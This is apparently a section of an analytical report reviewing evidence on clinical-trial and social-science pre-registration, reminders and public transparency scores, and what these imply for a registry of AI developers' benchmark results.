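A rule can change behaviour because people accept it, because they fear the penalty, or because it makes clear what they have to do. The FDA had apparently fined nobody under the results law, yet most sponsors eventually filed. Some must have done so because the law required it or because they thought a fine was possible. That the remaining 30% did not file suggests the limits of a legal duty when the penalty is not enforced.

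A small episode from 2005 comes closer to separating the two effects. The 1997 law required sponsors to name the treatment they were testing but did not specify how informative the entry had to be, so the registry's staff couldn't insist on a real name. The journal editors' policy also required the field. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug and vaccine trials had an entry such as "investigational drug". By October, Merck had corrected all but one of the 120, adding a drug name to 94 and a serial number to 25. The law's wording had not changed in that time, so the most likely reason for the corrections is that journals might have refused to publish the trials.

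GlaxoSmithKline corrected only 6 of its 53 vague entries and Pfizer only 4 of its 22, although both companies named the drug in nearly all their new entries. Merck may also have had its own reasons to look open, since it made Vioxx.

Refusing to publish unregistered trials has practical advantages over fines. An editor can ask for a registration number when a paper arrives, which takes a minute and comes when the author wants the paper accepted. The FDA has to find the overdue trial, confirm that the law covers it, write to the sponsor, wait, and then decide whether the case is worth pursuing. Still, Mathieu's sample included 89 unregistered trials. Refusal works only if editors check for registration, and authors can often take a rejected paper to another journal.

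Researchers find it harder to avoid funders' requirements. *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* found registry entries for each of 175 trials funded by Britain's Medical Research Council. In the council's preferred registry, researchers had registered half of the 2011–2013 trials in advance and seven of the eight from 2016–2017. In 2013 the council changed its grant terms to require researchers to use only that registry and acknowledge its funding there, but the change had no discernible effect.

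### Whether the findings changed

More registry entries are of limited use if papers keep reporting the same flattering results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded each trial at more than $500,000 a year in direct costs.

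Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, while all the later ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers who had declared a primary outcome could no longer replace it with a better-looking one. There is some support for this, since 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their declared outcome. That range is very close to the earlier success rate.

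The trials' dates fit this explanation poorly, though. According to the start years Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Researchers must have registered these trials after starting them, in some cases not long before publication. One large blood-pressure trial, for example, began in 1993 and was published in 2000. Only one of the 18 found a benefit, so the drop in success rates already appears among trials designed without a registry. Researchers who register late can still commit themselves to an outcome if they do so before analysing the data, but Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether registration came before publication.

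The institute's role could instead explain the change. Researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials themselves, whereas the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones. A funder that takes part in the design and analysis can insist that researchers report the planned outcome, even without a public registry. Because all the earlier trials were unregistered and all the later ones registered, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of the institute's involvement or anything else that changed around 2000.

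Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another effective treatment, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Industry involvement should have pushed results in the favourable direction. But they accepted that routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to add much benefit.

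Earlier trials may also have found more benefits because they more often measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to change than the rate of heart attacks. On a rough sort of the trials in the paper's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured outcomes of this kind, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But the drop remains among trials that measured illness or death, where 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

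Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 mega-trials (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, and that their results tended to be less favourable than those of the smaller trials before them. A rate of 8% is still low by comparison. Kaplan and Irvin rightly do not claim to have shown cause and effect, since they studied only 55 trials from one funder. Registration may well have contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but the fall is much too large to attribute to the registry alone.

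Trials of psychiatric drugs provide a more targeted test. Drugs tend to look better in trials their makers pay for. Oostrom (2020) studied whether this advantage changed once the law required registration. According to Abrams and colleagues' summary, Oostrom found that the requirement may limit the effect of sponsorship on a drug's reported efficacy. Better routine care or weaker new drugs should lower the results of all trials, but would not so obviously narrow the gap between sponsored trials and the rest. This kind of comparison is therefore less exposed to the problems in the heart trials.

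Oostrom also describes a different mechanism, in which registration brings out negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. If a company runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the five that succeed, the visible success rate is 100%. If registration brings out the other five, the rate falls to 50%, even though no trial's outcome or analysis has changed. A developer's eighteen unreported benchmarks present the same problem, so Oostrom's finding is the more relevant of the two for AI. But it concerns a legal requirement, so it offers little support for a registry that developers may ignore.

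### Three hundred early registrations

There is some direct evidence on how well researchers kept to their plans before the editors' deadline. Abrams and colleagues drew a random sample of 300 trials preregistered on ClinicalTrials.gov between March 2000 and 1 July 2005. Research assistants scored how specific each primary outcome was, from 0 to 5. In the scale's example, which is about fruit, "health" would score 0, "number of fruits consumed" 2, and "number of fruits consumed at school per week" 3. An outcome scoring 5 would also name the fruit and the school term.

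The average trial registered two primary outcomes, and the typical outcome scored about 3 for specificity. Even the most specific outcome in each entry averaged only 3.4. At that level, a researcher has committed to a general measure but can still choose when to take it and exactly how to construct it.

The assistants found papers for 278 of the 300 trials. On average, 80% of the primary outcomes in a paper matched the registered version. The average paper left out 0.4 registered outcomes and added 0.4 unregistered ones. Researchers registered two outcomes per trial, so the papers left out roughly one in five.

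The true record was probably worse than these figures, because ClinicalTrials.gov reset its database on 23 June 2005 and the earliest surviving entry for most of these trials dates from that day. A researcher could have registered one outcome in 2001, seen the data in 2004 and rewritten the entry to match, and nobody could now tell. Abrams and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits on how specific the plans were and how faithfully researchers followed them. Even after the reset, researchers changed a primary outcome in 51% of the entries and the description of the sample in 64%, sometimes no doubt for good reasons. An AI registry would need to keep every version of each entry from the day it opens so that readers can see such changes.

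This sample shows that some people file a plan in a registry and still depart from it in print. It can't show whether registration improved reporting, because Abrams and colleagues had no comparable group of unregistered trials. They also scored no medical trials from after July 2005, so the effect of the editors' rule on faithfulness remains unmeasured.

Results on the registry don't always match those in papers either. Hartung and colleagues (2014), also in Abrams and colleagues' review, took a 10% random sample of late-stage trials with results both in a journal and on ClinicalTrials.gov. The value of a primary outcome differed between the two in 20% of trials, and the number of people with a serious adverse event differed in 35%. Some of these discrepancies are surely clerical errors, but a reader who had only the paper would have had no reason to suspect any of them.

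### Cost, ethics approval and journals

Drug trials are expensive and slow, which made registration easier to impose and more informative than it would be for AI evaluations. Few sponsors could afford to run a heart trial costing $500,000 a year in ten different ways, and a registry entry adds almost nothing to that cost. A large trial takes years, so it's usually obvious whether it was registered before the results came in. A quick benchmark might take less time to run than to register.

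Researchers generally need an ethics committee's permission before they experiment on people, so an outsider with access to the committee's files can look for trials that never reached the registry. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication* examined 473 trials that a Swiss committee had approved between 2016 and 2020. Sponsors had registered 91.3% of them, but only 68.9% before enrolling the first patient. Companies registered 86.3% of their trials in advance, compared with 62.3% for academic researchers. The 41 unregistered trials would have been very hard to find without the committee's records.

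The FDA's check in 2002 worked in the same way, because companies had to apply to the agency before testing a new drug on patients. Ordinary AI benchmarks involve no human participants and need no such permission. Uplift studies are a partial exception because they recruit people, and ethics committees' files might be a good place to start counting them. For other evaluations, the nearest equivalent is the developer's private test logs.

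Finally, drug companies need journals, as academics do, because they want doctors to read favourable results in a journal they trust. This gave 11 journals enough influence to more than double industry's registry entries in five months without a change in the law. An AI developer doesn't need journals in this way, because it can publish its results on its own launch page.

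## Optional registration in economics and psychology

The American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for randomised trials in May 2013. Economists could ignore it without consequence for nearly five years, about as long as many medical researchers could ignore ClinicalTrials.gov. Since January 2018 the AEA's journals have had a much weaker rule than the medical editors'. They require authors to register field experiments, which take place in everyday settings such as schools or markets, but allow them to register as late as the day they submit the paper. Psychologists have mostly registered by choice, sometimes in return for a badge or a prize. A voluntary AI registry would probably work more like these two systems than like the medical one.

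### Who registers, and when

The AEA RCT Registry has grown quickly. It held 2,444 studies in April 2019, according to Abrams and colleagues, and more than 7,400 by 2023, according to Community Jameel's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT registry*. In mid-November 2026 it listed 13,114. Pre-registered experiments have also become more common in journals. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) counted seven papers with a pre-registered experiment in 19 leading journals in 2017 and 190 in 2023.

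A fast-growing registry can still miss most of a field's experiments. Abrams and colleagues found registry entries for only 8% of the working papers in an index of experimental economics. They found none for the trials published in the journal *Experimental Economics* between 2017 and mid-2019, apparently because economists didn't think laboratory experiments belonged in the registry. The share of all experiments that are registered may be even lower than 8%, since researchers have less reason to register experiments they abandon before writing them up.

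Researchers also register many trials too late for the entry to constrain them. Of 1,792 trials that started after 1 January 2014, researchers registered 47% before the intervention began, another 30% before it ended, and the rest afterwards. In *Pathways from Registration to Publication*, Leight, Asri and Imai (2024) looked at trials registered by the end of 2016 for which they found a journal article. In about 22% of cases, the article came out before the registry entry, once by 16 years.

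Some of these researchers may not have heard of the registry in time, but Abrams and colleagues conclude that many wait on purpose. They looked at 231 lead researchers who had registered several trials, at least one of them late. Researchers who were late only because they didn't know about the registry should have registered on time once they did. But 98 of the 231 registered more than one trial late, on dates over three months apart. A few may just be disorganised.

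The 2018 rule had a modest effect at best. In the AEA journals that published field experiments over the next year and a half, only 60% to 75% of those experiments had registry entries, although confusion over what counts as a field experiment may explain part of the shortfall. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* still had no registration policy in March 2025, yet roughly 60% of its randomised trials had entries, about the same share as in the association's flagship journal. The rule may have increased registration there too, because economists often register before they know which journal will accept the paper.

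### One trial, sixteen hypotheses

Only 11% of the 1,792 trials came with a pre-analysis plan. In the rest, researchers committed to little more than a list of main outcomes, often a vague one. Abrams and colleagues had assistants score the outcomes in 300 AEA pre-registrations for specificity, on the same 0-to-5 scale they used for medical trials. The most specific outcome in each entry averaged 2.5, compared with 3.4 in medicine. One team planned to compare male and female vendors at market stalls in India and listed "price paid" as an outcome, without naming the products or the period.

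The assistants found working papers for 119 of the 300 trials. About a quarter of the papers added a main outcome that wasn't in the registry, and about a quarter omitted a registered one. On average, 90% of the main outcomes in a paper matched the entry, but an entry that says only "price paid" is easy to match.

The registry is also an incomplete source of results. By April 2019, researchers had posted results or a link to a paper for just 21% of the 1,654 trials that had finished by the end of 2018. Leight and colleagues searched more widely for 898 field trials from the registry's first years and found something public for 86%: 535 journal articles, 158 working papers and 82 other documents. Most of these trials had public write-ups that researchers had never added to their registry entries.

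Many individual results were still not public, though. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) breaks 317 trials registered between 2015 and 2017 into 5,048 hypotheses, or about 16 per trial. Eight or nine years after registration, the average trial had public results for 42% of its hypotheses. Even trials with a paper had results for only 52%. The developer that reports twelve of its thirty benchmarks, or 40%, is close to the 42% average for all the trials.

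Having a detailed plan made little difference to whether researchers published their results. Trials with a pre-analysis plan had results for 44% of their hypotheses, which implies about 41% for trials without one. A plan may still discourage researchers from changing their analysis.

The available results do not show that economists were hiding failures. In the average trial, 64% of the reported results were null, meaning they showed no statistically significant effect. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues emailed some authors about missing results, and the ones they obtained were null about as often (68%), though they came from only 27 trials. Lost data and unfinished analyses may explain more of the gaps than embarrassment does. AI developers have a stronger motive to hide results because they can lose customers over a poor benchmark score, whereas an economist loses some prestige over a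 null result.

### Results that barely pass

Researchers who report a result may still have manipulated it, and outsiders can look for signs of this without seeing the data. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. They often express this with a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, for which the threshold is 1.96.

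The 1.96 threshold is a convention, so results slightly above it should be about as common as results slightly below. But a researcher who gets 1.90 might try a different set of control variables, get 2.00 and report that instead. If 200 unmanipulated results fall near the threshold, with 100 on each side, and researchers push 20 of them across, there will be 80 below and 120 above. A graph of all the results then shows a dip just below the threshold and a bump just above it. Journals that reject the 1.90s and accept the 2.00s produce a similar pattern, so the method can't separate manipulation by researchers from selection by editors. It also misses any manipulation that moves a result well past the threshold.

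In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted a trial as pre-registered if it was registered before it ended. Near the significance threshold, the share of significant results was only 2 percentage points lower in pre-registered trials, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their figures are compatible with anything from about 7 points lower to 3 points higher, so a small benefit remains possible.

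Among the pre-registered trials, the share of results just above the significance threshold was about 10 percentage points lower in those with a pre-analysis plan than in those without one. This difference is as large as the effect of the 20 altered results in the example. A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one.

| Trials | Articles | Advantage of a significant result |
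|---|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Pre-registered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Pre-registered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that registration improves credibility only when it includes a plan, but the table supports a more cautious reading. Trials registered without a plan look worse than trials that were not pre-registered at all. It is hard to see how filing a short form would make researchers manipulate more, so those who registered without a plan probably already differed from the others. In the threshold test, trials with plans did not differ significantly from trials without any pre-registration. Their 10-point advantage therefore depends on comparing them with the 39 articles registered without a plan, which did poorly.

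The difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold, which economists also use. Brodeur and colleagues separately graded how precisely each entry described its outcomes and found no clear link between that grade and manipulation. They also acknowledge that their own plan did not include the analysis of plans. The result is encouraging for detailed plans, but it is far from showing that a plan changes what a given researcher does.

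### Checking the claim about psychology

Vaccaro cites three papers for the claim that pre-registered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results. One of them, cited as "van den Akker et al., 2024", appears to be the comparison of 193 matched pairs in *Preregistration in practice*. Pick, Takola and colleagues also date that comparison to 2024 in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. If Vaccaro meant this paper, the citation does not support the claim.

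Van den Akker and colleagues expected pre-registered studies to report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies. They found that 69% of results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly smaller in the pre-registered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but chance could easily explain the gap. The clearest difference was in sample size, with a median of 216 participants in the pre-registered studies and 116 in the others.

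The comparison has its own weaknesses. Its margin of error is wide, so the true rate for pre-registered studies could be as low as about 55%. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. For pre-registered studies they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan, while for the others they counted nearly every result in the paper, including minor ones that are less likely to be significant. This may have made the rate for unregistered papers look too low.

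Studies without such careful matching usually do find a difference. Schäfer and Schwarz, in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect of 0.16 in pre-registered papers and 0.36 in a broad sample of other psychology papers. The pre-registered group included 16 registered reports, but these hardly explain the gap, since leaving them out raises the group's average effect only from 0.21 to 0.22. Van den Akker and colleagues describe a comparison by Toth and colleagues that found fewer positive results in pre-registered studies, though it included registered reports among them.

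Two newer comparisons also found positive results less often in pre-registered studies. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, results fully supported it in 61 of 134 pre-registered papers (46%) and 608 of 1,072 others (57%). *Brain Association Studies in 2024* looked for links between brain measures and psychological traits, and found at least one significant link in 21 of 26 pre-registered studies (81%) and 475 of 489 others (97%). The pre-registered studies were also more likely to be replications, which may explain some of the difference.

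Anne Scheel and colleagues found the largest gap in 2021, when they compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. According to van den Akker and colleagues' summary, the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other papers | What the registered group contained |
|---|---|---|---|
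| Van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | Pre-registered studies, matched by topic and year |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Pre-registered studies and registered reports |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Pre-registered studies and registered reports |
| Bennett and colleagues | 46% | 57% | Pre-registered sports science papers |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 81% | 97% | Pre-registered brain studies |
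| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Registered reports only |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable, because each team defined a positive result differently. Scheel and colleagues, for example, counted partial support as a success and found their ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". But a gap of 52 points is too large for definitions alone to explain. Registered reports also come with a promise of publication, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt.

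### Departures that papers leave out

Pre-registration may do so little partly because researchers often don't follow their plans, or don't tell readers when they change them. The journal *Psychological Science* gave badges to papers with pre-registered studies. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 such studies from February 2015 to November 2017. Two followed their plans exactly, and one disclosed every departure. Of the other 24, fifteen disclosed some of their departures and nine disclosed none, so readers who trusted the badge would have had an incomplete account of those studies.

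Researchers in other fields do little better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four of the papers checked (28%) kept to the plan or disclosed every change. In the sports science sample, 93 of the 134 pre-registered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different hypothesis or none. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that about a third of the estimates in pre-registered articles were for outcomes missing from the registry entry, and eight of the 83 articles reported none of their registered outcomes.

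Many departures are harmless. Brodeur and colleagues expected in their plan to analyse more than 400 articles and about 20,000 test statistics, but ended up with 314 and 15,992. They explain the difference in a footnote, so readers can judge it. Most of the economists Imai and colleagues surveyed would let researchers depart from a plan as much as they like, provided they document and justify the changes. But economics has no firm custom of listing departures in the paper, so readers usually have to compare the paper with the plan to find them.

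### Careful people, detailed plans and journal rules

Selection could explain much of the apparent benefit of registering. In psychology, the gap in positive results disappears in the study that matched papers most closely by topic, although different counting methods may have helped to hide it. Selection may also have affected the sports science results. Most of the registered papers had no matching hypothesis on file, so registration can hardly have held their authors to one, yet they still reported fewer successes. Clinical trials may account for part of this difference, since eight of the 19 journals required authors to register them. None of these studies assigned registration at random, so they can't show how much of any gap is due to selection.

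Requiring registration doesn't seem to achieve much if researchers only have to create an entry. In the AEA's journals, only 35% of the test statistics came from trials registered before they ended, even though registration was mandatory throughout the period Brodeur and colleagues studied. They also mention an unpublished 2015 study by Albert Fang and Macartan Humphreys, which found no change in the pattern of results near the significance threshold after medical journals made registration a condition of publication.

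Detailed plans are more promising. The AEA has never required a pre-analysis plan, so the 44 articles with plans show what can happen when researchers volunteer one, which is close to what developers would do under a voluntary AI registry. But the most careful researchers may have been the ones who volunteered, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credibility might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. Researchers who wrote a plan only to satisfy an editor could easily write a loose one.

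### From journal articles to launch pages

Academics have reasons to register that an AI company lacks. Imai and colleagues surveyed 519 experimental economists in June 2023, and 86% had pre-registered at least one study. Their main reasons were to signal credibility and to meet journals' requirements or recommendations. Enthusiasm clearly wasn't their only motive, since more than 80% of those with a very unfavourable view of pre-registration had still done it at least once, perhaps to satisfy a co-author or a journal. The respondents were probably keener on the practice than economists in general.

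Academic papers, unlike launch pages, are reviewed before publication. In the same survey, 70% of respondents said they looked at the registered plan at least some of the time when reviewing a paper. Some departures from the plan still go unreported, as the badge papers show.

The closest parallel to a developer testing its own model is a drug company testing a drug it hopes to sell. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined trials of drugs that regulators had not yet approved. In the trials without pre-registration, the number of results jumped at the 5% significance threshold, as it would if researchers or sponsors had favoured results that passed. This is a reason to worry about unregistered company tests, but it doesn't show that registering the trials would have removed the jump.

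On an AI model's launch page, the line between beating a rival and losing to it is similar to the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Outsiders could collect every published comparison in which a new model finished within one point of a competitor. If developers reported all their comparisons, narrow defeats should be nearly as common as narrow wins. A large surplus of narrow wins would suggest that developers were choosing their benchmarks or settings after seeing the scores. This test doesn't require a registry, and repeating it after one opened would help show whether reporting had changed.

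Registered results that go unreported should also be easier to count in AI than in economics. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues needed two people per trial to extract hypotheses from loosely written registry entries, and when authors checked the wording, they agreed with it only 82% of the time. A benchmark has a name, a version and a scoring rule, so software could compare a developer's registered benchmarks with those on its launch page in seconds.

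## Reminders, rewards and public scores in place of compulsion

When software finds a benchmark that a developer registered but never reported, someone can email the developer to ask for the result, offer a reward for it, or publish a list of the missing results. Researchers have tested reminders and rewards in randomised experiments, though only on academics. The evidence on public scores includes AI developers but is much harder to interpret.

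### A list of blank fields and a lottery

After a trial ends, the AEA registry asks economists to fill in up to 12 more fields, including links to the paper and the data. It sends them one reminder. Cavanagh, Kopper and Vilhuber (2025), in *Improving Results Reporting in RCT Registries*, surveyed 63 researchers with registered trials and found that only a third were confident they had seen the reminder. In interviews, 58% mentioned a lack of time and 58% saw little benefit in updating an entry. Only 8% worried about making information public. That share would surely be higher among AI developers.

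The team then ran an experiment on trials that had ended at least a year earlier and still had blank fields. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the team sent the researchers on each trial one of three emails, chosen at random, up to four times. One was close to the registry's standard reminder. Another listed the blank fields. The third offered anyone who completed the entry a place in a lottery for a $100 gift card.

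| Outcome | Standard reminder | Change with the list | Change with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 67.0% | +1.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Visited the page for updates | 10.4% | +1.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Average share of key fields filled | 7.6% | +0.4 points | −1.3 points |
| All key fields filled | 0.1% | +1.1 points | +0.8 points |

The main analysis covered 4,481 trials, or about 1,500 per email. At these rates, the standard reminder produced about two complete entries and the list about 18. The relative increase is large, but almost 99% of the entries were still incomplete. Neither email clearly raised the average share of key fields filled.

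Even the one-point gain may be due to chance. Cavanagh and colleagues ran 15 tests, checking three main hypotheses on five measures of completeness. If the emails made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 54%. These tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is well above 5%. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. After the correction, the p-values for the three hypotheses were between 0.53 and 0.74, far above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

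Any gain may not be due to the list alone either. According to the trial's registration, *Improving results reporting in research* (Cavanagh et al., 2023), the list and lottery emails both also had a large red button and two short arguments for updating the entry. Yet people who got the lottery email were 2.7 points less likely to visit the page than those who got the list. Perhaps the prize draw made the message look like spam.

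Some kind of email went out for every trial in the experiment, so the results can't show how much a reminder achieves compared with no email. The researchers also tracked entries month by month before and after the emails, but other things could have changed over the same period. They conclude that nudges helped a little and that fuller reporting probably requires larger changes in incentives. The same seems true for AI, since a company is unlikely to publish a bad score in return for a $100 gift card.

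### Asking for particular results

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues asked economists for specific missing results instead of a completed form. Having found public results for only 42% of the average trial's hypotheses, they randomly divided the same 317 trials into four groups:

- 51 trials whose researchers received no request;
- 90 whose researchers received an email encouraging them to report, with a blank results form;
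- 88 whose researchers received the same email with the form already filled in, showing each hypothesis, the closest published result and any gaps;
- 88 whose researchers received the pre-filled form and an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500.

The blank form raised the share of hypotheses with available results by 0.4 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The pre-filled form raised it by about 7 points, and the form with the offer of help by about 6. Only six teams accepted research assistance and none followed up on the offer of money, although lack of time is the reason economists give most readily. Researchers seem to have responded to evidence that somebody had read their plan and wanted a particular number.

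Most of the gain, however, came from locating results that were already public rather than from getting researchers to release unpublished ones. Of the 221 hypotheses whose results became available, 56% had public results that the team had missed. Another 19% had a published result that the team had judged inconsistent with the hypothesis. Counting only results that had not been available before, the two pre-filled groups gained 2.5 points instead of 6.2.

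The pre-filled forms also prompted researchers to explain missing results for about another 9% of hypotheses, 653 in all, from 48 trials. For 18% of these, the intervention had failed or never happened, and for 31% it had gone ahead but the team had no data. About 20% were still waiting for analysis, and for 19% the researchers had data but thought the sample too small to be informative. The rest involved bad data or disagreement with the team. About half of these gaps could never have been filled, so a tracker that treated every blank as a hidden failure would have been unfair. However, researchers may prefer to give respectable reasons, and those who never replied may have had less respectable ones.

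An AI registry could easily copy the pre-filled form. For the developer that registered thirty benchmarks, software could fill in the twelve published scores and prompt it about each of the other eighteen by name.

Even researchers who study this problem leave gaps in their own registry entries. The Cavanagh team's entry, last updated in November 2024, gave a completion date but no final sample size or paper. Hoces de la Guardia et al. (2024) kept the design of *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* private until July 2025 because the economists they planned to email could have read it in the registry. In November 2025 the entry's public fields still listed the details as due in July, although the plan was attached.

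### Unfinished entries in the German register

A German experiment produced a clearer effect with a simpler request. The German Clinical Trials Register held several hundred unfinished entries that the public could not see. Bieselt (2023, *Nudging in clinical trial registration*) randomly divided 756 of these entries into three groups. Researchers with entries in two of the groups got a single email, worded differently for each group, and those in the third got none.

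Five weeks later, researchers had completed 11% of the entries in the emailed groups (about 55 of 503) and 4% in the group that did not get the new email (10 of 253), according to Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025) in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*. The first economics experiment had no such comparison group, but this one did, so it shows that the message itself made a difference, even though the register was already sending automated reminders every six months.

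*New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration*, a post by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open trials, describes two emails, one warning researchers of the consequences of not registering and the other encouraging them to register. It reports no significant difference in completed registrations between the two. The encouraging email was much better at getting researchers to delete entries for studies that had never started, but the post mixes up the emails' labels, so this finding needs some caution.

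TranspariMED presents the experiment as evidence that registries can improve data quality with cheap emails. Deleting dead entries and completing abandoned ones does make a register more useful, but the main outcome was whether researchers completed the registration, not whether the information was accurate. The experiment also did not test whether researchers filed results.

It is probably much easier to prompt researchers to complete an entry than to file a result. Bieselt notes that most of the work comes at the initial application, after which there are usually only a few queries to answer. A researcher can deal with those alone in an afternoon. Filing a result may mean finishing an analysis, getting co-authors to agree and reporting publicly that the treatment failed. Similarly, an AI developer might correct a model's version number after a reminder but ignore a request for the model's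 score on a test it had failed.

### Reminders about a legal duty

Reminders have prompted researchers to file results that the law already required. In a 2014 experiment described by Franzen and colleagues, a team led by Maruani emailed investigators whose completed Phase IV trials, which study drugs already on the market, had no posted results, reminding them of the legal requirement to post. Six months later, 24% of these trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 14% of those whose investigators got no email. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014) notes that about three-quarters of trials on the registry had no results seven years after Congress passed the law.

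This ten-point effect is much larger than the 0.4 points from the blank form in economics. The legal duty may explain the difference, since an email about an overdue legal obligation is harder to ignore than one about good scientific practice. But the economists' trials were also much older, and many of those with missing results had none to report, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Individual report cards for researchers achieved little at the Charité, a large university hospital in Berlin. Franzen and colleagues sent them to 92 investigators responsible for 155 trials. Each card showed whether the trial had been registered on time, whether its results were public and what the investigator could still fix. Over the following year, six of the 102 trials with a published paper gained a link to it in the registry. Only one trial, also among those six, posted summary results.

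Investigators who answered a survey generally liked the cards, but only 49% thought the cards helped them improve their own trial's transparency. Adding a link was again the easy task, and almost nobody did the harder one. The study had no comparison group, and some trials had ended up to eight years earlier, so it can't show what a prompter card would do, but it does suggest that ignorance was not the main obstacle.

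### Naming late trials in public

A public tracker reminds sponsors to report and embarrasses those that don't. The EU Trials Tracker lists the universities, companies and other sponsors whose trials have missed European requirements to report results. Reporting rose from 50% in January 2018 to 84% in September 2023, according to Franzen and colleagues. This is the largest improvement linked to any form of public scoring in medicine, but the tracker launched alongside an advocacy campaign, politicians began demanding change from institutions, and universities tightened their own policies. Nobody randomly assigned sponsors to appear on the tracker, so its separate effect is unknown.

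Reporting has been less impressive in the United States, where a similar public tracker names late trials. In 2026 the FDA still found no results for about 30% of overdue studies. This makes it hard to credit the European improvement to naming alone, though it doesn't prove that the American tracker failed, because the rules and counting methods differ.

Some of the biggest gains came from inside institutions. After Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine set up a compliance programme, the share of its trial records that broke registration or reporting rules fell from 44% in 2015 to 2% in 2020. Such programmes audit records, chase the people responsible and help them file. An AI developer could similarly employ someone to check that every registered test has a result, but it would need a reason to pay for this, whereas American universities had a law to comply with.

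Medical trackers also need a record of what is due and when. A trial has a registered completion date and a legal deadline, so software can calculate that its results are, for example, 200 days late. For AI, Evaluation Cards can display a blank where a developer hasn't stated the temperature setting, but an unregistered test has no recorded due date, so no site can list its results as late.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

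The longest-running public score for AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it publishes about its main model. The latest edition on the index's website came out in December 2025.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Mean score | Top score |
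|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index's team searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team compiled the other six | 41 | 95 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 came when the team kept the same 100 indicators but began asking companies to write reports. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the improvement to this. Companies therefore disclosed more when the team asked them precise questions and promised to publish their scores. However, most of the new information was about data workers, computing power and usage policies, and some companies earned points just by saying that they used no human labour to create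 data.

The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter, so a company could lose points without hiding anything it had previously disclosed. The team also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them, the 2025 mean would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

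Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points, including Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14). Writer and IBM gained, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. AI21 Labs still scored 66 in 2025, up from 25 in 2023.

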